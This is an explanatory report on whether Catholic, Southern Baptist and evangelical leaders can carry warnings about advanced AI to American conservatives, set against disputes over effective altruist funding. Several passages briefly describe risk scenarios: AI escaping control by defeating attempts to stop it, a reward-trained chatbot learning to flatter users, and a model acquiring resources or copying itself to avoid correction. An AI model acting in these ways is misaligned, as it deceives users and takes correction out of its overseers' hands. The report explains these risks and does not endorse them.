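# Religious leaders as cross-partisan messengers on advanced AI

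## Why does it matter who warns American conservatives about AI?

Since 2019, popes, Catholic bishops, Southern Baptist bodies and evangelical pastors have published warnings about artificial intelligence, and since 2025, AI safety advocacy groups have sought them out as allies. Part of the reason is that a small circle of secular donors has funded much of the research and advocacy on the gravest risks from AI, and prominent conservatives treat those donors as political opponents. A Republican voter who would dismiss a warning from one of their grantees might listen to a bishop or a pastor. This depends on what conservatives object to in the current messengers and how much authority church leaders have over the people they address.

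Advanced AI here means systems near or above human ability across most tasks. The term includes superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control could lead to such an outcome, as could a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

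Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described leading researchers who put the chance at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species. Both can be true, since a 10% chance spread over decades is not an imminent danger. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify.

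### How effective altruists came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Members of the group pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Early effective altruists compared charities by lives saved per dollar.

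The argument that leads from global health to AI relies on expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. Longtermists, who form a branch of EA, also count the generations that would never be born, which makes the toll far larger. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest EA-linked grantmaker, gave the same reasoning in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026): "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome."

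Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given away about $7 billion, most of it from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it ranks causes by how many individuals they affect, how little money they already attract and how much good further money could do. AI safety had almost no other funders in 2015, which counted in its favour, and Coefficient began to build the field. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Other large donors include Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sam Bankman-Fried was another until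 his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022; he was later convicted of fraud.

The Inquirer reports that for about a decade this money went mainly to persuading elite institutions. It paid to train people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The funders and their grantees turned to the general public only recently, through video creators among others. The field therefore had many researchers but few spokespeople whom a churchgoing conservative would recognise when it entered mass politics.

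### The conservative case against the donors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, gave the complaint its best-known name in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who he said had bought a global publicity campaign (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

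That gap between the two countries cannot show what caused it. If donors had manufactured American distrust, we would also expect Americans to worry most about existential risk, the donors' own subject. But the Inquirer reported that existential risk came last among the public's concerns, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships, in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Fear of extinction has since become more common. In a September 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Trump officials had been attacking EA in public by then, so the fear spread despite their campaign.

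Sacks took his map of the network from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies media coverage of technology. Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of organisations that warn of existential risk from AI and has traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Her argument is narrower than his. In her Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she urges reporters to ask who is warning of runaway AI, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for the work. She also accuses the movement of changing its vocabulary when the politics change, from "human extinction" to "national security". A reader who accepts that account may well see a sudden interest in clergy as another attempt to repackage the same message.

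The largest figure in circulation comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to its executive summary, EA donors and people connected with the AI company Anthropic have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Weiss-Blatt's totals are much smaller because she counted something else. Her tally in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI panic, was half a billion dollars since 2014. It covered only work on existential risk and left out grants on nearer concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs. By late 2025 her figure had passed $1 billion.

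Grants from Coefficient Giving make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, and the summary has no breakdown by cause. Besides AI safety, Coefficient's grants have paid for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns to allow more housing, and better conditions for farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in giving across all causes that year. The $351 million for AI safety and security was at most about a third of that, and the share was smaller in earlier years. A good deal of the "machine" is therefore spending on other causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare. Buzzetti, the Bull Moose Project's president, nevertheless described the money in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* as spent "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

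The partisan part of the charge is better supported, and a conservative can conclude that these people vote for the other side without believing the $5.9 billion figure. The Bull Moose Project counts $135 million in political donations by Moskovitz, all to Democrats. It also puts the Democratic share of political giving at 99.8%, though its summary applies that percentage to $611 million from the whole donor class and its press release applies it to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left.

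Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network is more fragmented than its critics suppose, and that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. Adelstein's logic is sound, but the political problem remains, because voters who cannot judge a technical claim have to go by who makes it. A third reply points to the other side's funding. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It adds that the industry's own super PAC, Leading the Future, has taken money from the investment firm Andreessen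 Horowitz and from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. But the safety side is no longer the poorer one. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million in midterm spending by AI safety and populist super PACs, against $27.9 million from the industry's side.

Some of the hostility has little to do with money. EA asks people to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a neighbour's. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* attacks this idea, arguing that human obligations begin with family and those nearby. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) objects that such a philosophy has no reason to put America, or even humanity, first, and compares its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Shyam Sankar is an executive at Palantir, a defence software company with a stake in fast AI development, but his objection doesn't depend on who funds EA. By mid-September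 2026 the Department of War had taken up the objection, posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism."

Suspicion also falls on the donors' grantees and allies in Republican states. In April, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, that had lobbied for AI safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Both replied that they work with legislators of either party. The article also quoted a conservative researcher who warned of "nominal conservatives" moving left as liberal money reaches their institutions. In October, Wang's Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION* (2026) alleged a premeditated EA effort to build public support for a slowdown.

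People who want stricter limits on AI have also begun to complain, for the opposite reason. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead.

### A divided right

American conservatives are divided over AI, so a messenger would not have to overturn a single shared view. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026), published in The American Conservative in August, described the division, and Gage's guide to the factions separates a "Tech Right" from "MAGA Populists". The Tech Right, largely investors and company founders, expects abundance from AI, fears that regulation would give China the lead, and wants preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Trump has mostly sided with the Tech Right. He rejected an international slowdown in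 September 2026 and has written that opponents of data centres want to be "backwards and poor".

The populists see the same companies as a threat to children, workers and self-government. Their best-known voice is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and host of the podcast *War Room*. Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have together called for more oversight of AI (Hale, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has led what Politico called a "populist push" against Trump's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

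*AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a debate between the two camps in Dallas on 9 September 2026, a few minutes before Trump spoke across town. Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, faced Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a donor to Leading the Future. Lonsdale presented AI as the latest in a series of American technologies that includes the railroads and the 747, and suggested that Chinese influence operations were stirring up complaints about it. Allen answered that this claim rested in part on a report about 200 little-seen accounts. He said that technology had "deranged" children, that schools were falling into the hands of tech companies, and that billionaires had never consulted people like him. He also called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and were "out of control".

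Smith thought Allen dominated, though this is one reporter's impression of one hard-right crowd. The phrase about immigrants describes loss of control, the central worry of the EA-funded researchers, in the language of border politics, and the man who used it did not need their approval. Populists like Allen have their own speakers and, through the anti-data-centre group Humans First, their own bus tour.

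Clergy would add less with this audience than with conservatives who trust Trump on AI and see every call for limits as a left-wing project, or with populists who already resent the companies over their effects on children or jobs but have not thought about extinction. The Inquirer noted that the safety movement's new allies, including Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

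### What a trusted messenger has to achieve

A messenger effect is a change in an audience's opinion caused by who delivers a message rather than by what it says. The usual explanation is identity-protective reasoning, which means judging a message or its source by whether it threatens one's own group. A conservative who sees AI safety as a Democratic donors' project has a reason to reject a warning before considering it, and a speaker from inside the group removes that reason. Safety advocates see religious leaders as useful messengers for this reason. In December 2025, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that advocates hoped the pope could supply a rallying cry for regulation. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, as saying that faith leaders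 have "a real impact" on members of Congress who are guided by faith. MacKenzie's group benefits from that impact, so his statement is weak evidence for it.

A religious leader's message first has to reach its audience. A papal document can run to tens of thousands of words, and most Catholics who encounter it will do so through a homily or news report that emphasizes only parts of it. Pastor Michael Grayston spoke directly to his congregation when he led a discussion of AI at his church near Austin in November 2025, but hardly anyone else heard him.

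Listeners must then believe that the leader speaks for their own group. A Southern Baptist may respect a pope but still see him as the head of another church. A Catholic Republican belongs to both the pope's church and the president's party, and may side with the party when the two conflict. Learning that a distrusted donor paid for the message can weaken this belief too.

Finally, listeners have to accept that the subject lies within the leader's competence. Few churchgoers would dispute a pastor's standing to talk about teenagers who confide in chatbots. But whether a future system could escape its makers' control looks like a question for engineers, and even listeners who revere a pastor may dismiss the pastor's warnings about it. Clergy can reply that the question of who may impose such a risk on everyone else is moral, and that they don't need an engineering degree to address it. They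 also face competing religious arguments. The investor Peter Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist as someone who might exploit fear of AI to gain power, a reading that makes the call for regulation itself the danger.

Each step depends on the one before, so losses compound. If half of the intended audience hears a warning, half of those people accept the speaker as one of their own, and half of that group believe he knows the subject, only an eighth of the intended audience is left, and they may still disagree with him. These fractions are made up for illustration, and only experiments on religious persuasion can provide real ones.

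### Who can speak for a church?

The pope has the widest formal authority of any Christian leader, though Protestants owe him no obedience. Catholic law gives him full power over the whole church and calls for a "religious submission of the intellect and will" to his teaching on faith and morals, even where he does not claim infallibility. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter, is among the most authoritative documents he issues. Its moral principles carry more authority than its practical judgements, so a Catholic senator can accept what the pope teaches about human dignity and still vote against a particular AI bill.

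A bishops' conference is the assembly of a country's Catholic bishops, but it does not rule them. Each bishop governs his own diocese and answers to Rome. A conference can issue binding doctrine only if its bishops agree unanimously, or if two thirds of them agree and the Vatican confirms the text. In June 2025, a group of American bishops sent Congress a letter with recommendations on AI policy. The letter has much less authority than binding doctrine. It is advice from senior churchmen to legislators rather than parishioners.

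The churches of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, govern themselves, without a pope or bishops, and send delegates to an annual meeting that votes on resolutions. Richard Land, who led the SBC's public policy agency for 25 years, wrote in *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (The Christian Post, 2023) that a resolution is "not binding on the conscience of any Southern Baptist individual or entity," though he considered resolutions a serious indication of Baptist consensus at the time. About 12,800 delegates attended the 2023 meeting that approved the AI resolution, roughly one for every thousand of the denomination's 13.2 million members. Many churchgoers may never have heard about the vote.

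A local pastor has authority only in his own congregation, but its members know him and hear him most weeks, an advantage that popes and conventions lack. In Baptist and many independent churches, the members also hire him and can dismiss him, so preaching against their politics is risky. A Catholic priest has more room to say unwelcome things because his bishop, not his parishioners, appoints him.

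The possible audience is large. Chow puts white evangelicals at roughly a quarter of American voters, a figure from the 2024 campaign, and Catholics made up about a fifth of voters in that year's national exit poll. The Catholic share includes many Hispanic voters and many Democrats, so the two groups differ in ethnicity and politics as well as theology. Neither figure measures how many people a given leader can persuade. Many white evangelicals attend independent churches that no denomination speaks for, so anyone warning them about AI has to win over their pastors one at a time.

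## What has the Catholic Church said about advanced AI under Francis and Leo XIV?

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories accepted six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A bank that uses an algorithm to refuse loans, for instance, should be able to explain each refusal and should check that the algorithm does not penalise an ethnic group. The principles are voluntary, and none addresses systems that their makers can no longer correct. Microsoft and IBM sold AI, so the Vatican entered the field as a partner of the industry, five years before AI safety groups began to seek out clergy.

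Once chatbots had reached the public, Pope Francis went further and urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He acknowledged that some technologies could put human survival at risk. But he described loss of control as something closer to a spiritual failing, in which people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves.

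In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He called AI exciting and fearsome, and asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. He also discussed software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. A judge can overrule such a program, but a busy judge may stop trying to. Francis worried that people hand over decisions they could still make themselves. AI safety researchers also worry about a harder case, in which people try to regain control of a decision and fail.

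### What kind of document is *Antiqua et Nova*?

The fullest statement on AI from Francis's papacy is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of 117 paragraphs published on 28 January 2025. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it. Francis approved the text, as the Catholic magazine Commonweal reported, which makes it official teaching, though of a lower rank than an encyclical. In an essay also titled *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vienna ethicist Alexander Filipović describes the note as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican offices had already said about AI. The doctrinal department often issues notes to correct errors or condemn practices, but *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on this one, points out that it had no such purpose.

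In paragraph 5, the two departments ask parents, teachers, pastors and bishops to give the subject care and attention. A priest who preaches about AI is therefore doing what Rome has asked, and doesn't need encouragement from an outside group.

The departments begin with the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually call a machine intelligent if it does what an intelligent person would do. The departments respond that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes love, moral judgement and the search for God. By that standard, they write, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). They call AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (paragraph 35).

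This rests on the doctrine of the image of God, which holds that human beings bear God's likeness and so have a dignity no machine shares. Paragraph 34 applies the doctrine to how people value one another. If a person's worth depended on skills, a more skilful machine would be worth more than the person. The departments answer that worth does not depend on ability, and give the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering. American Catholics who oppose abortion already accept this premise, so they can object to a company that treats workers as obsolete equipment without borrowing arguments from effective altruism or the left.

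### Can a machine that does not think escape control?

The Vatican's definition of intelligence can make warnings about superintelligence harder to believe. A parishioner who hears that AI cannot think might reasonably conclude that it cannot outwit anyone. *Antiqua et Nova* calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality (paragraph 33), and a hurried reader could take that as reassurance.

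An AI system could escape human control without consciousness, moral understanding or an inner life if it pursued an objective well enough to defeat attempts to stop it. Chess programs have no soul, yet they beat every human player. *Antiqua et Nova* itself describes AI, in paragraph 30, as achieving goals and making decisions by computation. A Catholic can believe that no machine will ever be a person and still fear what a very capable machine might do.

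The departments define artificial general intelligence in paragraph 9 as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. They say some people expect it to lead to superintelligence, while others fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could one day "eclipse the human person". They don't estimate how likely either outcome is.

Paragraph 45 comes closest to AI safety researchers' worry about loss of control. The departments write that as models learn more independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish", and they ask how to ensure that AI works for people and not against them. A speaker who wants to raise this worry with Catholics can quote the paragraph without misrepresenting it.

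In the same paragraph, the departments also write that AI systems, however autonomous, ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. Many safety researchers would dispute this assumption. Developers of modern systems reward some behaviour during training rather than simply writing in a goal, and the system may learn an aim that only overlaps with the one they intended. A chatbot rewarded when users approve of its answers, for example, may learn to flatter them. If goals can go wrong in this way, the designers' good intentions are not enough, and the question at the end of paragraph 45 is more serious than the departments' account suggests.

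*Antiqua et Nova* holds people responsible for what AI does. Only a human being is a moral agent (paragraph 39), so a company cannot blame its model for the harm the model causes. The document acknowledges that even specialists often cannot trace how a deep neural network reached its result (paragraph 44), and it asks for accountability at each stage of a decision made with AI. It also calls for regulation that holds all legal entities answerable for what their systems do (paragraph 46). This suits conservatives who already distrust technology companies, because it directs attention to the executives.

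### Survival and idolatry

The departments discuss existential risk directly only in the note's section on war. After condemning weapons that kill without human judgement, they argue in paragraph 101 that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and they say this danger demands serious attention.

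Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 102 that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but that its misuse by people with malicious intentions is the more immediate and pressing concern. An advocate who quotes paragraph 101 and leaves out paragraph 102 would therefore misrepresent the Vatican's position as of January 2025, as would a sceptic who told Catholics that Rome regards extinction as science fiction.

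The focus on weapons will also lead readers of paragraph 101 to picture a particular route to catastrophe, in which armies build autonomous systems and lose control of them. AI safety researchers worry as well about systems with no military purpose, such as a commercial model that acquires resources or copies itself to avoid correction. The Vatican's long record on nuclear weapons and modern war gives it standing to discuss the military danger, but it has less to draw on when discussing non-military systems.

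The passage on idolatry, in paragraphs 104 to 106, has no equivalent in the secular safety literature. The departments argue that as people lose touch with God, some will look to AI for meaning, and that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. They consider AI more seductive than older idols because, unlike them, it can at least seem to speak, and they refer to Revelation 13:15, where the image of a beast is given speech. They conclude that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and become slaves to their own work. Paragraph 106, which Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reprinted, ends with a verse from the Book of Wisdom saying that a man who makes idols "is better than the objects he worships since he has life".

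For a religious audience, the idea of idolatry may explain the race to build superintelligence better than a probability of extinction does. It identifies a motive, the wish to create something greater than oneself and submit to it, and gives a reason to condemn the project even if it succeeds. Catholics who accept this argument would be only partial allies of safety researchers, who would normally have no objection to a superintelligence that everyone could control. The Catholics might still object if people began to depend on it as they should depend on God.

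Peter Thiel uses biblical prophecy to argue against calls for regulation, while the Vatican departments use the Bible to warn AI's admirers. Catholics who hear both have two readings from the same tradition, but only the departments' reading has a pope's approval.

### The nearer harms

Most of *Antiqua et Nova* concerns harms that AI can cause without being superintelligent. Commonweal observed that news coverage focused on oversight and regulation, while much of the text is a reflection on what a human being is. Churchgoers who know the note only through the news have probably missed the argument behind its recommendations.

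*Antiqua et Nova* grants that AI can raise productivity and create jobs, but argues that it often forces workers to keep up with machines, deskills their jobs and places them under automated surveillance (paragraph 67). It also warns that more powerful AI could leave human labour with no economic value (paragraph 68). The Vatican's position is that government payments to people who lose their jobs would not be enough, because work is also a way to grow, form relationships and contribute to a community. Many economists would instead treat the loss of work as a problem of income that such payments could solve.

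This point applies to advanced AI, although it does not use the word "superintelligence". A system able to do every cognitive task would threaten the value of nearly all office work, even if it stayed under human control. The departments ask that AI assist human judgement and not replace it (paragraph 70), which conflicts with the stated aim of companies trying to automate most work.

On relationships, the departments write that no AI application can feel empathy, and that presenting AI as a person to defraud someone is a grave ethical violation (paragraphs 61 and 62). They worry that children who grow up with chatbots will come to treat teachers as dispensers of information. They also warn that adults who seek companionship from a machine risk exchanging real relationships for "a lifeless image". They acknowledge, however, that AI could help people connect with one another.

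Several of the departments' warnings are about power. In paragraph 53 they warn that the few companies that control the main AI applications could manipulate consciences and the democratic process. In paragraph 90 they add that governments or others could use surveillance to control how believers express their faith. Concern for religious freedom is common among American conservatives, and here it leads the departments to support regulation. In paragraph 93 they call for regulators to monitor surveillance. Paragraph 96 covers AI's use of energy and water, which opponents of data centres also complain about.

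In medicine and education too, the departments want people to use AI but make the judgements themselves. AI may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but a human being must decide how to treat the patient (paragraph 74). It may give a pupil quick feedback, but a pupil who lets it write an essay does not learn to reason (paragraph 82). The departments do not ask for a halt to research on advanced AI, and neither did Francis in his message or his G7 speech.

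### Why Leo XIV took his name

Robert Prevost, the first pope born in the United States, was elected on 8 May 2025. Two days later he told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo XIV mainly because of Leo XIII, who had responded to the industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*. He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution and developments in AI that posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

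*Rerum Novarum*, published in 1891, began modern Catholic social teaching. In it, Leo XIII rejected socialism and defended private property as a natural right. He also insisted that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers could form associations, and that the state should protect workers from abuse. A conservative American Catholic can therefore cite a pope who defended property and still demanded limits on what owners did with it.

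The parallel with industrialization works well for lost jobs and concentrated wealth, since in both periods a new technology strengthened owners against workers. It works less well for loss of control, because a nineteenth-century mill owner could always stop the looms, and the dispute was over who should benefit while they ran. If an AI system could resist its owner, better wages and stronger unions would not solve the problem. The timing also differs. Leo XIII wrote more than a century after factories began to transform Britain, while Leo XIV's encyclical on AI came about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

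In the months after his election, Leo often spoke about the young, raising harms that parents can see for themselves. In a message to a June 2025 conference on AI in Rome, he called AI above all a tool and raised its possible effects on children's intellectual and neurological development. In his January 2026 message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, he warned about chatbots that show too much affection and are always available.

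### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released it ten days later. Its subtitle describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026).

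Leo presented the letter himself at a Vatican event in which Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also took part. Leo described AI there as an "epochal turning point", as the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports, and warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes his invitation to "keep on building the worksite of our time" as "artisans of hope".

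One of the encyclical's images is the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them and confuses their language. The story suits an argument about AI because the builders are skilled, and their fault lies in what they want to use that skill for. It is also familiar to Protestants and Jews, unlike a passage of Catholic social doctrine.

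Leo denies that AI is morally neutral. *Antiqua et Nova* had already said that technical activity "is not neutral in character" (paragraph 36) and that products carry the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them (paragraph 41). If a tool were only as good or bad as its user, the law could punish misuse and leave developers alone. Someone who accepts Leo's premise has a reason to examine how a company trains a model, and for what purpose, before anyone misuses it.

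Leo also calls for "disarming" AI. He used the word on the evening of his election, when he wished the crowd a peace that was "unarmed and disarming", and again four days later, when he asked journalists to disarm their words. The word connects AI with the Church's teaching on war, which the encyclical also discusses. As part of that teaching, Francis had already asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Americans who distrust disarmament may hear the word differently, especially those who believe that China would gain from any restraint.

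His treatment of data as a shared good extends the older doctrine that God intended the goods of the earth for everyone. Catholic teaching permits private property but holds that owners have duties to others. The doctrine raises a question about the text, images and conversations used to train AI models, since millions of people produced them and a few firms profit. Populists who resent technology billionaires could find this attractive, while the Tech Right is likely to see it as a threat to property.

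The Church's statements on AI, work and regulation also build on Leo XIII's teaching in 1891 that the state should protect workers when the market does not. Catholic legislators who accept these principles still have to decide which laws would put them into practice.

### Bishops and advisers

On 9 June 2025, a year before the encyclical, the chairmen of several committees of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote to members of Congress about AI policy. They asked legislators to put human dignity and the common good at the centre of their work on AI. Their concerns included families, workers, education, health care and war, and they wanted AI to support human judgement without replacing it. The list closely follows the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova*, published less than five months earlier. Loss of control was no more prominent in the bishops' requests than in the note.

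Individual Catholic advisers have gone further than the bishops. The best known is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He advised Francis on AI and served on the United Nations' AI advisory body. He also popularised the term "algorethics" for the effort to build ethical principles into algorithms, and the term appears in the Rome Call.

In October 2025 Benanti signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports it. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. This call for a conditional ban on one technology is far more specific than anything in *Antiqua et Nova*.

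Benanti signed only for himself. Catholics owe no religious submission to a papal adviser's opinion, so an advocate would be wrong to tell a parish, based on his signature, that "the Vatican" wants superintelligence banned. A Catholic could still use the note to defend such a ban. If control over self-learning systems may diminish, and if a threat to humanity's survival demands serious attention, then prudence might require developers to wait until they can show that they will keep control. A Catholic who opposes the ban can also cite the note, which praises scientific work as collaboration with God and predicts that AI will help the sick and the poor, and argue that people would die because of the delay. The two would disagree about how near the danger is and whether a ban would work, which the note does not settle.

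## What have Southern Baptists, other evangelicals and other faiths said?

Southern Baptists have no central authority like the Vatican to write for them, but they began publishing on AI earlier than most churches. In 2019 and 2023 they addressed governments and the future of the technology, but in 2025 and 2026 they mostly advised ministers on matters such as whether to use a chatbot to prepare sermons.

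### The 2019 statement of principles

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the SBC's public policy agency, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. Experts in business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology drafted it, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, and the count later passed 70. They included J. D. Greear, then the SBC's president, and Jim Daly of the conservative ministry Focus on the Family, whom WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* also lists. The Christian Post named the conservative commentator Erick Erickson among them. Conservative churchgoers already knew these signatories. They signed six years before AI safety groups began to court clergy, so it would be hard to portray their statement as a product of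 effective altruist money.

The signers spoke only for themselves, and some, such as the theologians Michael Horton and Richard Mouw, were not Southern Baptists. The ERLC can publish statements, but it cannot require any church to accept them.

Each of the twelve articles pairs an affirmation with a denial. On work, for example, the signers affirm that AI can help people do their jobs, and deny that humanity should use it to move towards "lives of pure leisure". The ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*, includes the full text as an appendix.

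In Article 11, the signers say that the public should have a role in AI policy and that neither developers nor governments should set the norms alone. They also oppose states or companies using AI to violate God-given rights. Article 10 requires "human oversight or review" of lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. Pope Francis later called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The evangelicals' demand is less strict, since a commander who reviewed strikes afterwards might satisfy it.

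Two passages are relevant to loss of control. The signers say in Article 11 that people should never delegate governing authority to AI, however advanced it becomes. This rules out handing over power voluntarily but doesn't address a system that takes power against its makers' wishes. In Article 12, the signers expect AI that will "far surpass many human abilities", but they say they don't fear it because they believe God is omniscient and nothing people create can thwart his plan or replace humanity as his image bearers.

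Russell Moore, who then led the ERLC, said in the agency's news release that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

Christianity Today also found critics among people who welcomed the statement. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text before publication, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. The gap matters because Baptists believe that pride and greed corrupt everyone, including engineers and investors. A fuller treatment of that belief would have given them a reason rooted in their own faith to distrust a race between companies.

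### The 2023 resolution

In June 2023, delegates to the SBC's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted a resolution on AI and emerging technologies. An ERLC spokesperson said it was the first definitive statement on the subject passed by a national denomination (McWhorter, 2023, *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI*). SBC resolutions are not binding.

The wording seems to have started with Keith Myer, a local pastor in Maryland. His proposed text, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), opens with the same clauses as the version the delegates approved. The SBC's resolutions committee presented the final version, and Brent Leatherwood, who by then led the ERLC, credited the committee with writing it.

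The delegates asked civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They included "regulate" but named no agency, rule or type of system. The request may still matter in Washington, because lobbyists can cite the vote when they tell a senator that Southern Baptists favour some regulation of AI. Leatherwood called the resolution the cornerstone of the ERLC's future advocacy on AI, and Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, wrote that it would guide the denomination's government lobbyists.

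The delegates said little about advanced AI. They expected machines to surpass human ability "in particular ways" and warned of dangerous and dehumanising outcomes if people used them without godly wisdom. They did not mention a system that resists correction. They wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to its end, rather than embrace it uncritically or reject it out of fear. They confessed in their final clause that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can usurp his power.

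A Southern Baptist could take this to mean that AI cannot wipe out humanity, because God has reserved the end of the world for himself. These delegates still wanted leaders to regulate AI, just as Baptists who trust in providence still buy insurance and vote for a strong military. Their belief that history will end as God intends leaves open how many people a war, a plague or a machine might kill before then.

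### From public policy to the church office

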